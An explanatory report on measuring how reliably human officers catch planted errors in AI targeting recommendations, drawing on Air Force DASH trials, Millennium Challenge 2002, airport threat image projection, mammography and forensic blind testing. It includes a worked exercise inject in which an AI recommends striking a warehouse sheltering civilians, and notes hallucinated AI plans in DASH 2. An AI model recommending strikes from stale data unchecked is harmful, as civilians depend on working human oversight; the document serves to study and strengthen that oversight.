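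The control group supplies the fictional data that the headquarters' software works from, so it can cause an error by sending a new report to the officers but not to the AI.

Because an AI model may answer differently each time, the controllers should run it in advance, save the flawed recommendation and release the saved copy at the planned time. They also need similar recommendations without errors to measure how often approvers flag a sound one by mistake.

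With hundreds of people at a scripting workshop, word of the planted errors would probably get out. To keep them secret, the main events list can show each flawed recommendation as a routine entry, while a few controllers keep a separate list of which entries are wrong.

### A worked inject

Suppose a division headquarters in an exercise uses AI to recommend artillery targets. On 3 May, a drone filmed the enemy storing ammunition in a warehouse. At 18:00 on 13 May, a patrol reported that the enemy had emptied the building and that about 200 displaced civilians were sheltering there. The patrol's report is in the intelligence database, but the controllers have kept it out of the AI's data.

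Massachusetts publishes a blank *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form* for civil emergency exercises, and its fields would suit a military exercise just as well.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event number | 214 |
| Time | Expected: 14 May, 14:00. Actual: the controller fills this in |
| Via | The AI software's normal list of targets |
| Objective | Check that the intelligence behind each target is current |
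| Who delivers | The controller in charge of the software's data |
| Recipient players | The intelligence analyst and the targeting officer |
| Event description | The AI recommends a target from an 11-day-old record |
| Inject | "Strike the warehouse at 15:30. Ammunition store, confirmed by drone." |
| Expected action | An officer finds the patrol's report and stops the strike |
| Expected outcome | The warehouse comes off the target list before 15:30 |

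To score the inject, the tester must also write down who should notice the error and by when. In this headquarters, the analyst must look up the latest report on every target by 14:30. The targeting officer checks the analyst's work by 15:00, when the commander decides. The order goes out at 15:30, so the staff has 90 minutes in all. A miss at 15:00 counts against the commander only if the page to be signed showed the record's date.

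| What happens by 15:30 | Score |
|---|---|
| An officer stops the strike and cites the patrol's report | Catch |
| An officer delays the strike for a new drone flight because the record is old | Catch |
| An officer drops the target to save ammunition | Stopped for another reason |
| An officer stops the strike after a hint from a controller | Miss |
| The order goes out | Miss |

If nobody notices, the controllers stay silent until 15:30. They could then simulate the strike and send reports of dead civilians. That would teach the staff a memorable lesson, but it would also warn them to look for more errors and could take up the rest of the day. If the aim is to measure the catch rate, it is better for the controller playing the artillery battery to accept the order, report a breakdown and let the target lapse. The staff learns of the error at the review. All of this has to stay on the exercise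 network, since test data have entered live warning systems before.

### What trials of AI-generated plans have measured

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week event, software developers build tools for the officers who direct air battles, and the officers try them in a simulated fight. After the first event, in April 2025, an Air Force colonel said that machine support could greatly reduce decision time and improve decisions, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. The next two events produced numerical results.

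| Experiment | AI tools | People |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025: matching weapons to targets | 10 options in about 8 seconds | 3 options in about 16 minutes |
| DASH 3, September 2025: planning courses of action | Under 1 minute, with up to 97% of plans viable | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans viable |

The DASH 3 figures come from *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account. They compare the best tool with typical human performance, so the average tool may have had a smaller lead.

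Some of the AI's plans in DASH 2 were flawed. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said that the AI's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. The U.S. Department of War says the software was as accurate as people and that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90% in one case.

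The organisers of DASH 3 monitored the output and saw no hallucinations (incorrect or irrelevant output). But even with the best tool, 3% of plans were not viable. Neither Henley nor The War Zone mentions planted flaws or a count of who caught the flaws that occurred. Laboratory studies of military decision aids do count how many flaws people catch.

The organisers of DASH 3 could have measured a catch rate with little extra work. They had already judged which plans were viable, so they only needed to record which unviable plans the officers accepted. However, natural errors would have accumulated slowly.

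Planting errors would also have been easy. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so people announced airfield closures and delays manually, a method known as white carding. If the organisers had told the officers about a closure but not the AI, the AI might well have recommended the closed airfield.

The officers also came to trust the tools, and a catch rate would help to interpret that finding. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, was sceptical at first but came to see some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Her growing trust is justified if officers reliably find what is wrong with the other 20%, but nobody reported measuring whether they do.

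Checking is also getting harder as the number of options grows. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer would have about 0.6 seconds to look at each of one tool's solutions as they appeared. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the unit that hosts the experiments, told SIGNAL Media that a human will always make the final decision, but that the number of available decisions is "great" and they come faster and faster.

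*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley, September 2026) describes another two-week experiment in the series, in which a Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. The reported gain was again speed.

### Artificial tempo and suspicious players

NATO wants exercises to replicate real operations but acknowledges that they don't get the same attention or resources. For example, its planning template suggests enough staff for an "extended day shift". Officers who sleep every night may catch errors that they would miss at 03:00 in a real war. But planners often fit a busy week's events into a few days, and the extra workload may make those officers miss more. The tester should record the hour and the workload with every planted error.

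Players also know that somebody wrote every message they receive. Like pilots in a simulator, they may search for trouble much harder than usual. But simulated data also contain accidental mistakes, which can have the opposite effect. In a large US war game in 2002, the simulated ships' defences began firing at commercial traffic as soon as the organisers switched them on. An officer who has seen a few such glitches may notice that the patrol's report contradicts the AI and dismiss the contradiction as another glitch. Asking the officers at the review what they noticed and how they interpreted it can reveal this.

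A single exercise is also too short to give a precise catch rate. If the tester plants eight errors and the staff catches six, the Wilson interval runs from 41% to 93%. An exercise is better at finding a desk where the checks have broken down. If an analyst misses all eight errors, their true catch rate is probably below a third.

### Controllers who protect the schedule

An exercise template from ShakeOut, which organises earthquake drills, allows controllers to prompt players or initiate some of their actions to keep the exercise going. Similarly, the officer who directs a NATO exercise changes the events list as needed to meet its objectives. This makes sense in training, where a stalled exercise wastes everyone's time, but it can ruin a measurement. Suppose the script has the staff evacuate the civilians from the warehouse at 16:00. At 15:20 nobody has noticed them, so a controller phones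 to ask whether anyone has read the patrol's report. An officer then stops the strike, and the log records a catch even though the controller prompted it. To avoid this, planners should make sure that no later event depends on the staff catching the error.

The best-known dispute over controllers' interference concerns that 2002 war game, Millennium Challenge, which assessed a concept for fighting quick, decisive campaigns. It involved more than 13,500 personnel, and U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls it the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the simulated enemy. His forces struck first and defeated a simulated US Navy battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

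Van Riper set out his objections in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified 11 years after a researcher requested it. A retired naval officer judged that the attack had destroyed or disabled major warships and four amphibious ships. The control group ruled that only four ships had been lost, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper writes that the group based this number on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [the US side] to continue the exercise".

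The control group also rejected events that Van Riper's team asked to add to the events list. In one, terrorists would have shot down a civilian aircraft carrying US forces. The controllers explained that the computer processing the deployment schedule was short of memory, and that they couldn't stop or change the run.

From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave instructions directly to the enemy's chief of staff. Controllers told enemy air defence units to switch on their radars so that US forces could destroy them, and planned to turn off any that survived. A week later, when the US side lacked the strength to attack four islands, the control group had the troops on two of them surrender.

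General Kernan, whose command ran the event, gave the other side's account in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He confirmed that the fleet had been sunk but blamed the simulation. Live ships had to use training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet there too, although the Navy would normally fight from beyond the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because of the attacks on commercial traffic.

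Kernan defended the later restrictions on practical grounds. The transport aircraft for a live landing were available for only 36 hours, so the organisers couldn't wait for simulated chemical weapons to disperse. Kernan thought Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. Nextgov (2002) reported that General Peter Pace drew the same distinction between an experiment, which organisers can adjust to see what results, and an exercise, which allows freer play. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the results in advance, and said that two of the four main concepts weren't ready to go forward, an unlikely result if the experiment had been rigged to succeed.

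Kernan's explanation is a good reason to distrust the first result. According to Van Riper's report, the naval officer partly corrected that result by discounting every hit by an air-launched missile, because the simulated ships couldn't shoot those missiles down. The correction saved only one cruiser, but it didn't account for the fleet's position near the coast. Even if the first result was unfair, the control group's replacement result wasn't evidence either, because the group had chosen it to keep the event going.

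A tester who plants an error can script the flawed recommendation but must not interfere with the officers' response. If a software fault spoils the inject, for example by hiding a patrol's report, the tester should discard the result rather than decide what the officers would have done.

### Who keeps the score

Millennium Challenge also produced an unplanned targeting error. Kernan said that a specialist had not used all the available information when choosing a weapon to destroy a site containing chemical or biological weapons, and that the strike would have had "horrific" effects on civilians. He said the choice never reached the force commander. Van Riper describes what seems to be the same strike, but says that the commander decided to bomb the site and that the control group ruled there were no casualties. It is hard to tell from these accounts who had the chance to catch the mistake,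 which a log of what each desk saw and approved would have shown.

In a review, a tool can also get credit for the controllers' help. During Millennium Challenge, the US commander presented a planned raid as evidence that a new way of assessing the enemy worked. Van Riper writes that the control group had supplied the information for the raid directly, and that staff later worked backwards to connect it to the assessment's database. An AI system could get the same undeserved credit if controllers quietly corrected its recommendations.

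NATO's rules allow a headquarters to grade itself. The commander who schedules an exercise validates its results, and may also command the headquarters being trained. Only feedback on training and an internal assessment are compulsory. NATO also provides for an independent director of evaluation, whose team assesses units about to go on standby. That team would be well placed to keep the list of planted errors and score each one. A headquarters without an evaluation team could borrow observers from another headquarters and have them submit the scores before its own commander sees them.

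## Planted images in live airport baggage screening

Airports plant test items during ordinary baggage screening, and one European airport planted almost 1.2 million of them in four years. A week-long staff exercise may yield only eight planted errors, and everyone in it knows that the war is fictional. The airport's data were extensive enough that researchers could check whether a screener's score on planted items stays consistent and whether it predicts how well that screener finds real ones.

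### How threat image projection works

Buser and colleagues describe the system for cabin baggage. A planted gun goes through five steps.

1. The screener logs in with a personal ID, so the software can record each response under the right name. In the EU, a screener may inspect images for only 20 minutes before taking a break or moving to another position.
2. The software picks a few of the passing bags and merges a stored X-ray of a gun into the image of the real bag, at a random position. Nothing on the screen marks the bag as a test.
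3. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button. If the screener doesn't react in time, the software records a miss.
4. A message immediately reveals whether there was a planted image, and whether the screener caught or missed it.
5. If the gun was a planted image, the screener examines the bag again without it, since the bag could also contain a real weapon. If the screener raised an alarm and there was no planted image, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.

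Airports typically plant images in 1% to 4% of bags. Buser and colleagues studied an airport where the rate was 2.9%. The average screener there saw 345 planted images in half a year, which implies about 12,000 bags screened.

The European Union's (2015) airport security rules made much of this procedure law. The software must give no hint that a planted image is coming, and it must store each screener's results for at least 12 months. It must also display a message if an attempt to plant an image visibly fails. A headquarters could copy the last rule, because an officer who sees a half-loaded recommendation and gets no message about it may start looking for tests instead of errors.

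For checked baggage, where screeners often can't see the real bags, the software can show them a complete stored image of a bag with a bomb in it. The EU's rules require that screeners be unable to tell such an image from one of a real bag. The library of stored images must also be large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same one again within 12 months.

### The image library

The airport in Buser and colleagues' study had two types of X-ray machine, each with its own library of about 1,000 threat images. At least 60% of the images in each library showed bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other items. Each object appeared from four angles, so each library contained only about 250 objects. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year.

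At that pace, screeners probably came to recognise some of the planted images. Someone who worked there for all four years at the average rate would have seen about 2,760 of them, while the two libraries together held about 2,000 at any one time. Staff at a headquarters that reuses its planted errors would probably start to recognise them sooner.

The EU requires a much larger library if an airport wants planted images to count as training. The library must contain at least 6,000 images of at least 1,500 different threats, and screeners must spend at least a third of their working hours on machines that use it. Otherwise, they need six hours of classroom or computer training every six months.

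### Consequences of a low score

Screeners in the EU who operate X-ray machines must renew their certification at least every three years. To renew it, they must pass a standard image test and an evaluation of their performance at work. Those who don't complete the renewal in a reasonable time, normally within three months, lose their authorisation.

The EU also prescribes extra training for screeners whose catch rate on planted images falls below a threshold, according to Buser and colleagues. The regulation leaves further technical details of TIP to a separate Commission decision. *Security Training & Consultancy* (2014), a notice from Renful Premier Technologies, which sells software for analysing the results, lists figures for rules that were about to take effect. Airports would evaluate each screener every four months, or later if the screener had not yet seen 80 planted images. The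 screener would have to catch at least 75% of them and raise fewer than 25% false alarms. Anyone who fell short would train on their weaknesses and then take a standard image test. The figures may have changed since.

Applied literally, such a rule would misjudge many screeners. A screener whose true catch rate is 80% would score below 75% on 80 images about one time in nine by chance. With three evaluations a year, that screener would have a more than one in four chance of failing at least one. A screener whose true rate is 70% would pass about one evaluation in five. Some airports go beyond retraining and reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, which makes such mistakes more serious.

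### How consistent the scores are

Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners between July 2015 and June 2019. They split each screener's results into two random halves covering the same period and measured reliability by how closely the halves agreed, repeating this 10,000 times. Reliability grew with the number of images almost exactly as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts, even though the images varied in difficulty because each appeared in a different bag.

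About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 while the average catch rate was below 90%, which it was for the first five half-years. After that, the same reliability required more and more images per screener.

| Reliability | Images needed, first half-year | Images needed, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

In the last half-year, more than half of the screeners had seen too few images for a reliability of 0.7, and none had seen enough for 0.9. The average catch rate had risen and screeners differed less from one another, while the scores had not become noisier. Screeners may have improved through experience or training, or they may only have become familiar with the images, and the data are not enough to tell which.

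Hofer and Schwaninger had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about cabin baggage in 2005. They followed 333 screeners for seven months, with one planted image for every 50 bags, and compared each screener's catch rate on odd and even days. The correlation was 0.19 with one month of data and 0.33 with all seven. Because each figure describes only half of the data, the second can be corrected with the Spearman–Brown formula, which raises it to about 0.50, still well below 0.7. Correlations between successive months ranged from 0.32 to 0.58.

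In the same paper, scores were far more consistent for 74 screeners of checked baggage than for the cabin screeners. Their scores on odd and even days correlated at 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after 16 months. These screeners saw harder and more frequent planted images, one for every 30 bags. Their system also showed each bomb in a fixed position in a fixed bag, which removed one source of luck. The cabin screeners had spent several weeks with the same image library before the study began and were already catching nearly everything.

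The two papers conflict less than they first appear to. Planted images in cabin baggage screening can give a usable score if there are enough of them and screeners still miss some. Scores at Buser and colleagues' airport were moving towards the ceiling that Hofer and Schwaninger had found.

### Whether they predict the detection of real weapons

A consistent score could still measure the wrong skill, such as recognising artificial images. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that artefacts in the images inflate scores only slightly, but that doesn't prove the scores predict how well screeners detect real threats. To find out, researchers need covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport try to take a real gun or knife, or a mock bomb, through the checkpoint.

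Buser and colleagues compared screeners' results on planted images with their results on covert tests. They used only covert tests with the item in the baggage, and for each test they averaged the screener's results on planted images from the six months before and the six months after. Because some of the planted images came after the covert test, the study measured an association rather than a forecast in the strict sense. They controlled for the type of item, the checkpoint, the machine and test difficulty.

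Screeners found the hidden item in 79% of the covert tests. For each standard deviation higher that a screener scored on planted images, the odds of finding the item were 1.46 times as high, with a 95% interval from 1.25 to 1.72. (The paper's text gives 1.481, but the coefficient in its table, 0.381, corresponds to 1.46.) If an average screener finds 79% of the items, one who scores a standard deviation above the mean would find about 85% (82% to 87% across the interval), and one who scores a standard deviation below it would find about 72%.

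The difference is real but modest, and the difficulty of the covert test mattered far more. According to the model, a screener with an average score would find a gun in 82% of the easiest tests at one checkpoint, 61% of the medium-difficulty tests and 35% of the hardest. A screener scoring one standard deviation higher would still find only 44% in the hardest tests. The effect of difficulty may be somewhat exaggerated, because the airport's quality control team reassessed each test's difficulty after the outcome was known.

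The paper is inconsistent about the number of covert tests. The abstract reports 1,184 tests of 474 screeners, but the description of the sample reports 1,194. The first figure is probably right, because the account of the analysis repeats it and it matches the average given there of 2.53 tests for each of 468 screeners. The difference of ten tests would hardly affect the result. A larger discrepancy is harder to dismiss, because the separate counts for guns, bombs, knives and other items add up to 1,483, which the paper doesn't explain.

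In an earlier study, *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) mainly examined whether a tablet test with 72 simulated bags could predict how well US screeners performed at work, and found that it could. They also compared planted images with covert tests. Buser and colleagues report that Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another, and concluded that the validity of planted images remained unclear. On a poster about the same research, Mitroff and colleagues disclosed that two of them co-owned a company that assesses aviation security performance. This gave them a possible commercial interest in the tablet test, though not an obvious one in the comparison with planted images.

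These mixed results don't contradict the larger study. When each screener faces only two or three covert tests, individual results depend mostly on luck, which hides most of any relationship. If the true catch rate rises by about six percentage points per standard deviation, as it did at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the correlation between a person's two scores would be only about 0.2. A study needs nearly 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, so a smaller one could easily find nothing.

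### Covert tests as an independent check

Covert tests use a real object in a real bag, so there are no software artefacts, and no message tells the screener that it was only a test. They can also cover hand searches and pat-downs, which planted images can't. Buser and colleagues think airports need both methods, partly because screeners who meet threats only as planted images may assume that a bag is harmless once the software reports that it planted nothing.

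But covert tests produce very little data on each screener. If screeners' true catch rates in covert tests have a standard deviation of about six points, reaching a reliability of 0.7 would take roughly 100 tests per screener, or more than 150 years at the rate of 2.53 tests in four years. An airport can use covert tests to check whether its planted images work as a measure, or how well a whole checkpoint performs, but it can hardly use them to rank individual screeners.

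The United States has used planted images on a large scale. Police Magazine described a programme in which the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tested screeners every day at every US airport. Screeners who missed detonators, timers, batteries or simulated explosives went to remedial training.

The best-known US results are much worse than the European airport's 79%. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover Department of Homeland Security investigators had taken mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Screeners caught only 4% (Wilson interval about 2% to 12%), so bad luck can't explain the failure. In 2017 ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80% in a later round of tests.

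These numbers don't show how often people who inspect X-rays catch threats. In one of the 2015 attempts, an investigator set off an alarm, but the officer who did the pat-down missed a fake bomb taped to the investigator's back. The government classified the detailed results, so outsiders can't separate failures of the machines, the procedures and the staff, or judge how well the investigators hid the items. At the European airport, test difficulty alone moved the catch rate from 82% on easy tests to 35% on hard ones. Any result is also reliable only if nobody warned the checkpoint in advance.

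A headquarters could run a similar check by writing most of its planted errors by hand, as an airport uses stored images, and occasionally giving the AI an outdated bridge report so that it makes an error of its own. If officers caught 90% of the handwritten errors but only 60% of the AI's own, the handwritten ones would be too easy.

### The missing false-alarm rate

Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false-alarm rate, even with more than a million planted images. Screeners stop many bags because the passenger left in a laptop or a large bottle of liquid, and the software counted these stops together with false alarms. The system also records an alarm without a planted image when a screener finds a real gun. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin data, the share of bags on which screeners raised such alarms ranged from 0% to 19%. A screener could therefore have a high catch rate because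 they stop many bags.

The system for checked baggage avoids this by planting harmless bags too. Hofer and Schwaninger's library combined each of 64 bombs with eight bags, and also included every bag without the bomb. A headquarters gets the same benefit by also planting a sound version of each flawed recommendation.

Airport research also casts doubt on *d*′, which assumes that suspicion varies equally for targets and harmless items. In X-ray images it seems to vary more when a threat is present, and Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, prefers a modified version:

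*d*ₐ = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(catch rate) − *s* × *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *s* is the spread of suspicion for harmless bags divided by the spread for bags with threats, about 0.6 in recent studies. The choice of measure can change which officer scores higher. In the earlier example, the selective officer had a *d*′ of 2.3 and the suspicious colleague 1.4, but with *d*ₐ and the airport value of *s*, they score 2.0 and 1.8. Nobody knows the right value of *s* for written recommendations, so a headquarters should give little weight to a difference in *d*′ between two officers whose false-alarm rates are far apart.

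### From bags to recommendations

The airport results give reason to trust comparisons between scores more than the scores themselves. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of planted images should not be expected to catch 90% of real threats, which are harder to find on average. Similarly, a headquarters could use planted errors of constant difficulty to see whether a planning cell is improving, but a 90% catch rate on those errors would not show that the cell catches 90% of real ones.

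The procedure after an alarm also carries over, except that a headquarters would need an equivalent of the airport's hand search. An officer who catches a planted error can see immediately that it was a test and then review the sound version, just as a screener looks at the bag again. But if an officer questions a fuel figure and the software shows that the recommendation was not a test, the officer may assume the figure is correct. An airport would search the bag by hand in such a case, and a headquarters would need a similar check, such as having a second officer compare the figure with the fuel report.

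Whether the statistics carry over depends on how many recommendations the approver reviews. An officer who reviews 400 a week handles 10,400 in half a year, nearly as many as the screener's 12,000 bags, and could accumulate planted errors almost as quickly. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a commander who approves five plans a day would see about 19 planted errors in half a year and would need more than two and a half years to see 100.

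The commander's decisions also vary more than a screener's. A screener answers the same question about every bag, and opening the bag shows whether the answer was right. One plan may fail because of fuel and the next because of the risk to civilians, and a commander can be good at spotting one problem and poor at spotting the other. There is therefore no reason to expect a commander's overall catch rate to behave like a screener's. Many plans also contain no clear error to catch, only a choice on which experienced officers disagree.

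The most important difference from checking AI recommendations is that the screeners in Buser and colleagues' study searched each image themselves, because the X-ray machines had no automatic detection of explosives. The results show how well people find rare targets, but little about whether people follow bad advice.

That may change as airports adopt AI. EU Global Threats (2026) describes software that recognises threat objects in X-ray images. An airport with such software could plant an image of a gun and suppress the alarm, or put an alarm on a harmless hairdryer. These tests would check for the same errors of omission and commission as planting mistakes in a headquarters' AI recommendations.

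## Planted cases in radiology and laboratory work

Radiologists who screen for cancer face much the same task as baggage screeners, because nearly all the images they read show no cancer. Hospitals and researchers have tested them in two ways. One is to give them a test set, a collection of images with known answers, which they know is a test. The other is hidden insertion, which means slipping images with known answers into their ordinary work under invented patients' names. Laboratories also use hidden insertion to test the analysis of urine, blood, bullets and fingerprints.

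### Test sets

Everyone who reads mammograms for the NHS Breast Screening Programme in the UK takes part each year in a scheme called PERFORMS. Each set has 60 difficult cases, with a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes how experienced radiologists choose the cases and mark the cancers using biopsy reports. Readers then examine the cases on their own screening centre's image system.

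Test sets are useful because ordinary screening is slow to show how well a reader performs. In rich countries, screening finds roughly 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Look how far we have come*, an article about the Australian training programme BREAST. A radiologist who reads 100 mammograms a week would have 40 to 75 cancers to find in a year. If the radiologist missed one, it might go unnoticed until the woman's next screening, one to three years later.

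The BREAST programme lets radiologists read its test sets either at a workshop or at their own clinic. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 workshop readings with 237 clinic readings, by a total of 335 radiologists, and found no significant difference in overall performance. Different people chose each setting, but the result suggests that moving a test into the workplace, where people still know it is a test, doesn't by itself change how they do on it.

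One set is also too small to measure a single reader's detection rate precisely. If 20 of its 60 cases contain cancer and a reader finds 16 of them, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 58% to 92%.

### Mammograms hidden in routine work

Evans and colleagues used both methods on the same images. They chose 50 mammograms with a visible cancer and 50 from women who stayed cancer-free for at least two years. Over nine months, they added these to the screening work of 14 breast radiologists at a large teaching hospital, who read mammograms in batches a few hours or days after the X-ray. Each planted case went to only one radiologist, so each radiologist saw seven or eight. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, which implies that roughly one mammogram in 70 was planted.

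The hospital's ethics board had approved the study and the radiologists had consented in writing to take part, but nobody told them which cases were planted. Each planted case had an invented name, identification number and date of birth, though the researchers kept the true year of birth, presumably because a woman's age affects how a radiologist reads her mammogram. They also kept the planted cases out of official reports. Radiologists found out that a case was planted when they tried to file a final abnormal report, so those who passed a cancer as normal were not told. None of the 14 reported recognising a planted case beforehand.

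Nine months after the last insertion, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours.

| | Routine work | Test session |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |

The 30% is 15 missed cancers out of 50, so its Wilson interval is wide, from 19% to 44%. But the difference in misses is too large to attribute to chance, unlike the difference in false alarms. All 15 cancers were detectable. In the test session, all six radiologists found the same seven, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight.

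Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses in ordinary work mainly to the prevalence effect, because cancer was much rarer there than in the test session, where half of the cases contained it. They admit that the session also differed in that the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient depended on them. If anything, they argue, the radiologists should have tried harder when the patients seemed real. Whatever the cause, a headquarters that tested its officers only in such a session could measure a catch rate of 88% when the rate in ordinary work was 70%.

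The radiologists might also have remembered some of the mammograms, but leaving out the cases they had already seen barely changed the test-session results. *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* tested memory directly in a "worst-case" stress test. Thirty-three readers said they remembered 50% of the chest X-rays they had seen before, but also 20% of those they had not. Allowing for guesses, they recognised a little over a third of the X-rays they had seen. Written recommendations may be easier to remember than X-rays, since an officer can recall a detail such as the name of a bridge.

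### Whether test-set scores match clinical performance

The evidence from PERFORMS suggests a real but weak connection between test scores and screening performance. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, compared the test scores of 447 British readers with three years of their screening results. They sorted the readers into four groups by how many cancers they detected and how many women they recalled for further tests. Readers who detected many cancers had higher test scores than readers who detected few and recalled many women. But the reported statistics imply that the group a reader was in accounts for less than 4% of the variation in test scores.

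Sorting people into four groups discards information, so the true connection may be stronger. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2018) report in *The relationship between breast screening readers' real-life performance and their associated performance* that an earlier regional study found a strong correlation between test and real detection rates. Either way, a PERFORMS score is a poor basis for deciding which of two readers is better at work.

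*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur and colleagues, 2008) compared radiologists' performance in the clinic and the laboratory, and its result seems to contradict the result from the hidden mammograms. Nine experienced radiologists read a cancer-rich set of mammograms in the laboratory, including some they had previously read in the clinic. On average, they performed significantly better in the clinic. Radiologists in the Swedish study of screening mammograms were also worse at distinguishing cancers from normal cases when the set contained many cancers.

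Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. The striking result in Evans and colleagues concerns missed cancers, whereas Gur and colleagues looked at sensitivity and specificity together. But that can't be the whole explanation, because performance in the hidden-insertion study was still better in the laboratory when measured by *d*′, which combines sensitivity and specificity. It works out at about 1.4 in routine work and 1.8 in the test session. With only 50 cases of each kind, though, the difference could be due to chance.

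The choice of cases may matter more. Many cancers are found because a radiologist recalled the woman, so a test set drawn from a radiologist's own past work can make their performance in the clinic look better than their performance on the test. Evans and colleagues deliberately included some cancers that earlier readers had missed. Similarly, if a headquarters replayed only errors its officers had caught at the time, the replay could make those officers look worse than they had been, but never better.

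Gur and colleagues also found that the radiologists differed more from one another in the laboratory than in the clinic. A test set can therefore exaggerate the gap between the best and worst readers, which is another reason not to rank officers by their scores in a simulator.

### Why laboratories hide their tests

Accredited forensic laboratories must take proficiency tests, in which an outside supplier sends samples whose contents it already knows. Analysts usually know which samples are tests. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* lists some ways this makes a laboratory look better than it is. Staff may measure a test sample several times and report the average, though they measure an ordinary sample only once. Anecdotal evidence suggests that some laboratories also stop other work and recalibrate their instruments before a test.

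In a 1977 study, researchers sent laboratories some samples identified as tests and others disguised as routine submissions. The laboratories missed more substances in the disguised samples and also reported more that weren't there.

### Cervical slides

In an early example of planting cases in computer-assisted cervical screening, researchers added 195 abnormal slides to 20,000 that people had twice judged normal. PAPNET, a neural-network system, picked out images of suspicious cells, and trained technologists decided whether each slide was abnormal. They recognised only 44% of the planted slides, but these slides were hard cases, since earlier screeners had passed all of them as normal.

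The researchers then raised the share of abnormal slides from about 1% to 81% and had three technologists assess them independently. Together the three recognised 83% of the abnormal slides, counting any slide that at least one of them recognised. The researchers thought the technologists had become unusually alert, but three people who each recognised 44%, and whose misses were unrelated, would together find 1 − 0.56³, or 82%. People tend to miss the same difficult slides, so individual technologists probably did improve, but by much less than the rise from 44% to 83% suggests.

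The test also can't distinguish the technologist's errors from PAPNET's. If PAPNET never displayed the abnormal cells, the technologist could not have found them. Similarly, an officer who sees only the AI's summary of a bridge report can't notice what the summary leaves out.

### Urine specimens

The largest routine programme for secretly testing laboratories was probably in drug testing of US transport workers, who take about 6.3 million tests a year. From 1990, employers had to send their laboratories fake specimens that looked like real ones and carried invented identifiers. They sent three for every 100 real specimens at first, and one per 100 from 2001, with a maximum of 50 a quarter. In the early years, about 80% of the fake specimens from large employers contained no drugs.

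That mix makes sense when someone can lose their job over a false alarm. A headquarters worried about officers rejecting sound recommendations could likewise plant more sound ones than flawed ones.

*Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (Department of Transportation, 2017) reports that officials reviewed the results and found no laboratory problems with false positives since the rule that lowered the rate of fake specimens. Whenever a result disagreed with the expected answer, the manufacturer of the fake specimen was at fault. The review does not offer similar reassurance about drugs that laboratories failed to detect. There also seem to be no figures on how often staff recognised a specimen as fake.

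The Department of Transportation's *Part 40 Final Rule* (2017) ended the requirement from 1 January 2018. Officials concluded that the programme had served its purpose. Inspectors already visited the laboratories twice a year, the laboratories took declared tests every quarter, and workers could have a second portion of their specimen tested elsewhere. Dropping the requirement would save at least $3.1 million a year.

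The government kept blind samples in the drug testing of its own employees. The rules reprinted in J. J. Keller's *subpart j blind samples submitted by an agency* require federal agencies to add at least 3% blind samples, of which about 75% are negative, 15% positive and 10% adulterated or substituted. Guidelines in the Federal Register (2023) also require laboratories to include in every batch of the initial drug test at least one control that looks to the analysts like a donor's specimen. This control checks the chemistry of that batch, while the agencies' blind samples also check the paperwork and reporting.

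### Blind cases at the Houston Forensic Science Center

The most detailed account of hidden insertion comes from the Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police. It began planting fake cases in 2015 and extended the practice to six sections over three years. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that by 2018 the target was 5% of each section's completed cases, or about 71 cases a month in all.

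By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of these cases. They knew they were taking part in a check in 40 cases, and they recognised 51 (6%) of the other 861 as fakes.

| Section | Blind cases completed | Recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Blood and urine | 381 | 13 (3%) |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (11%) |
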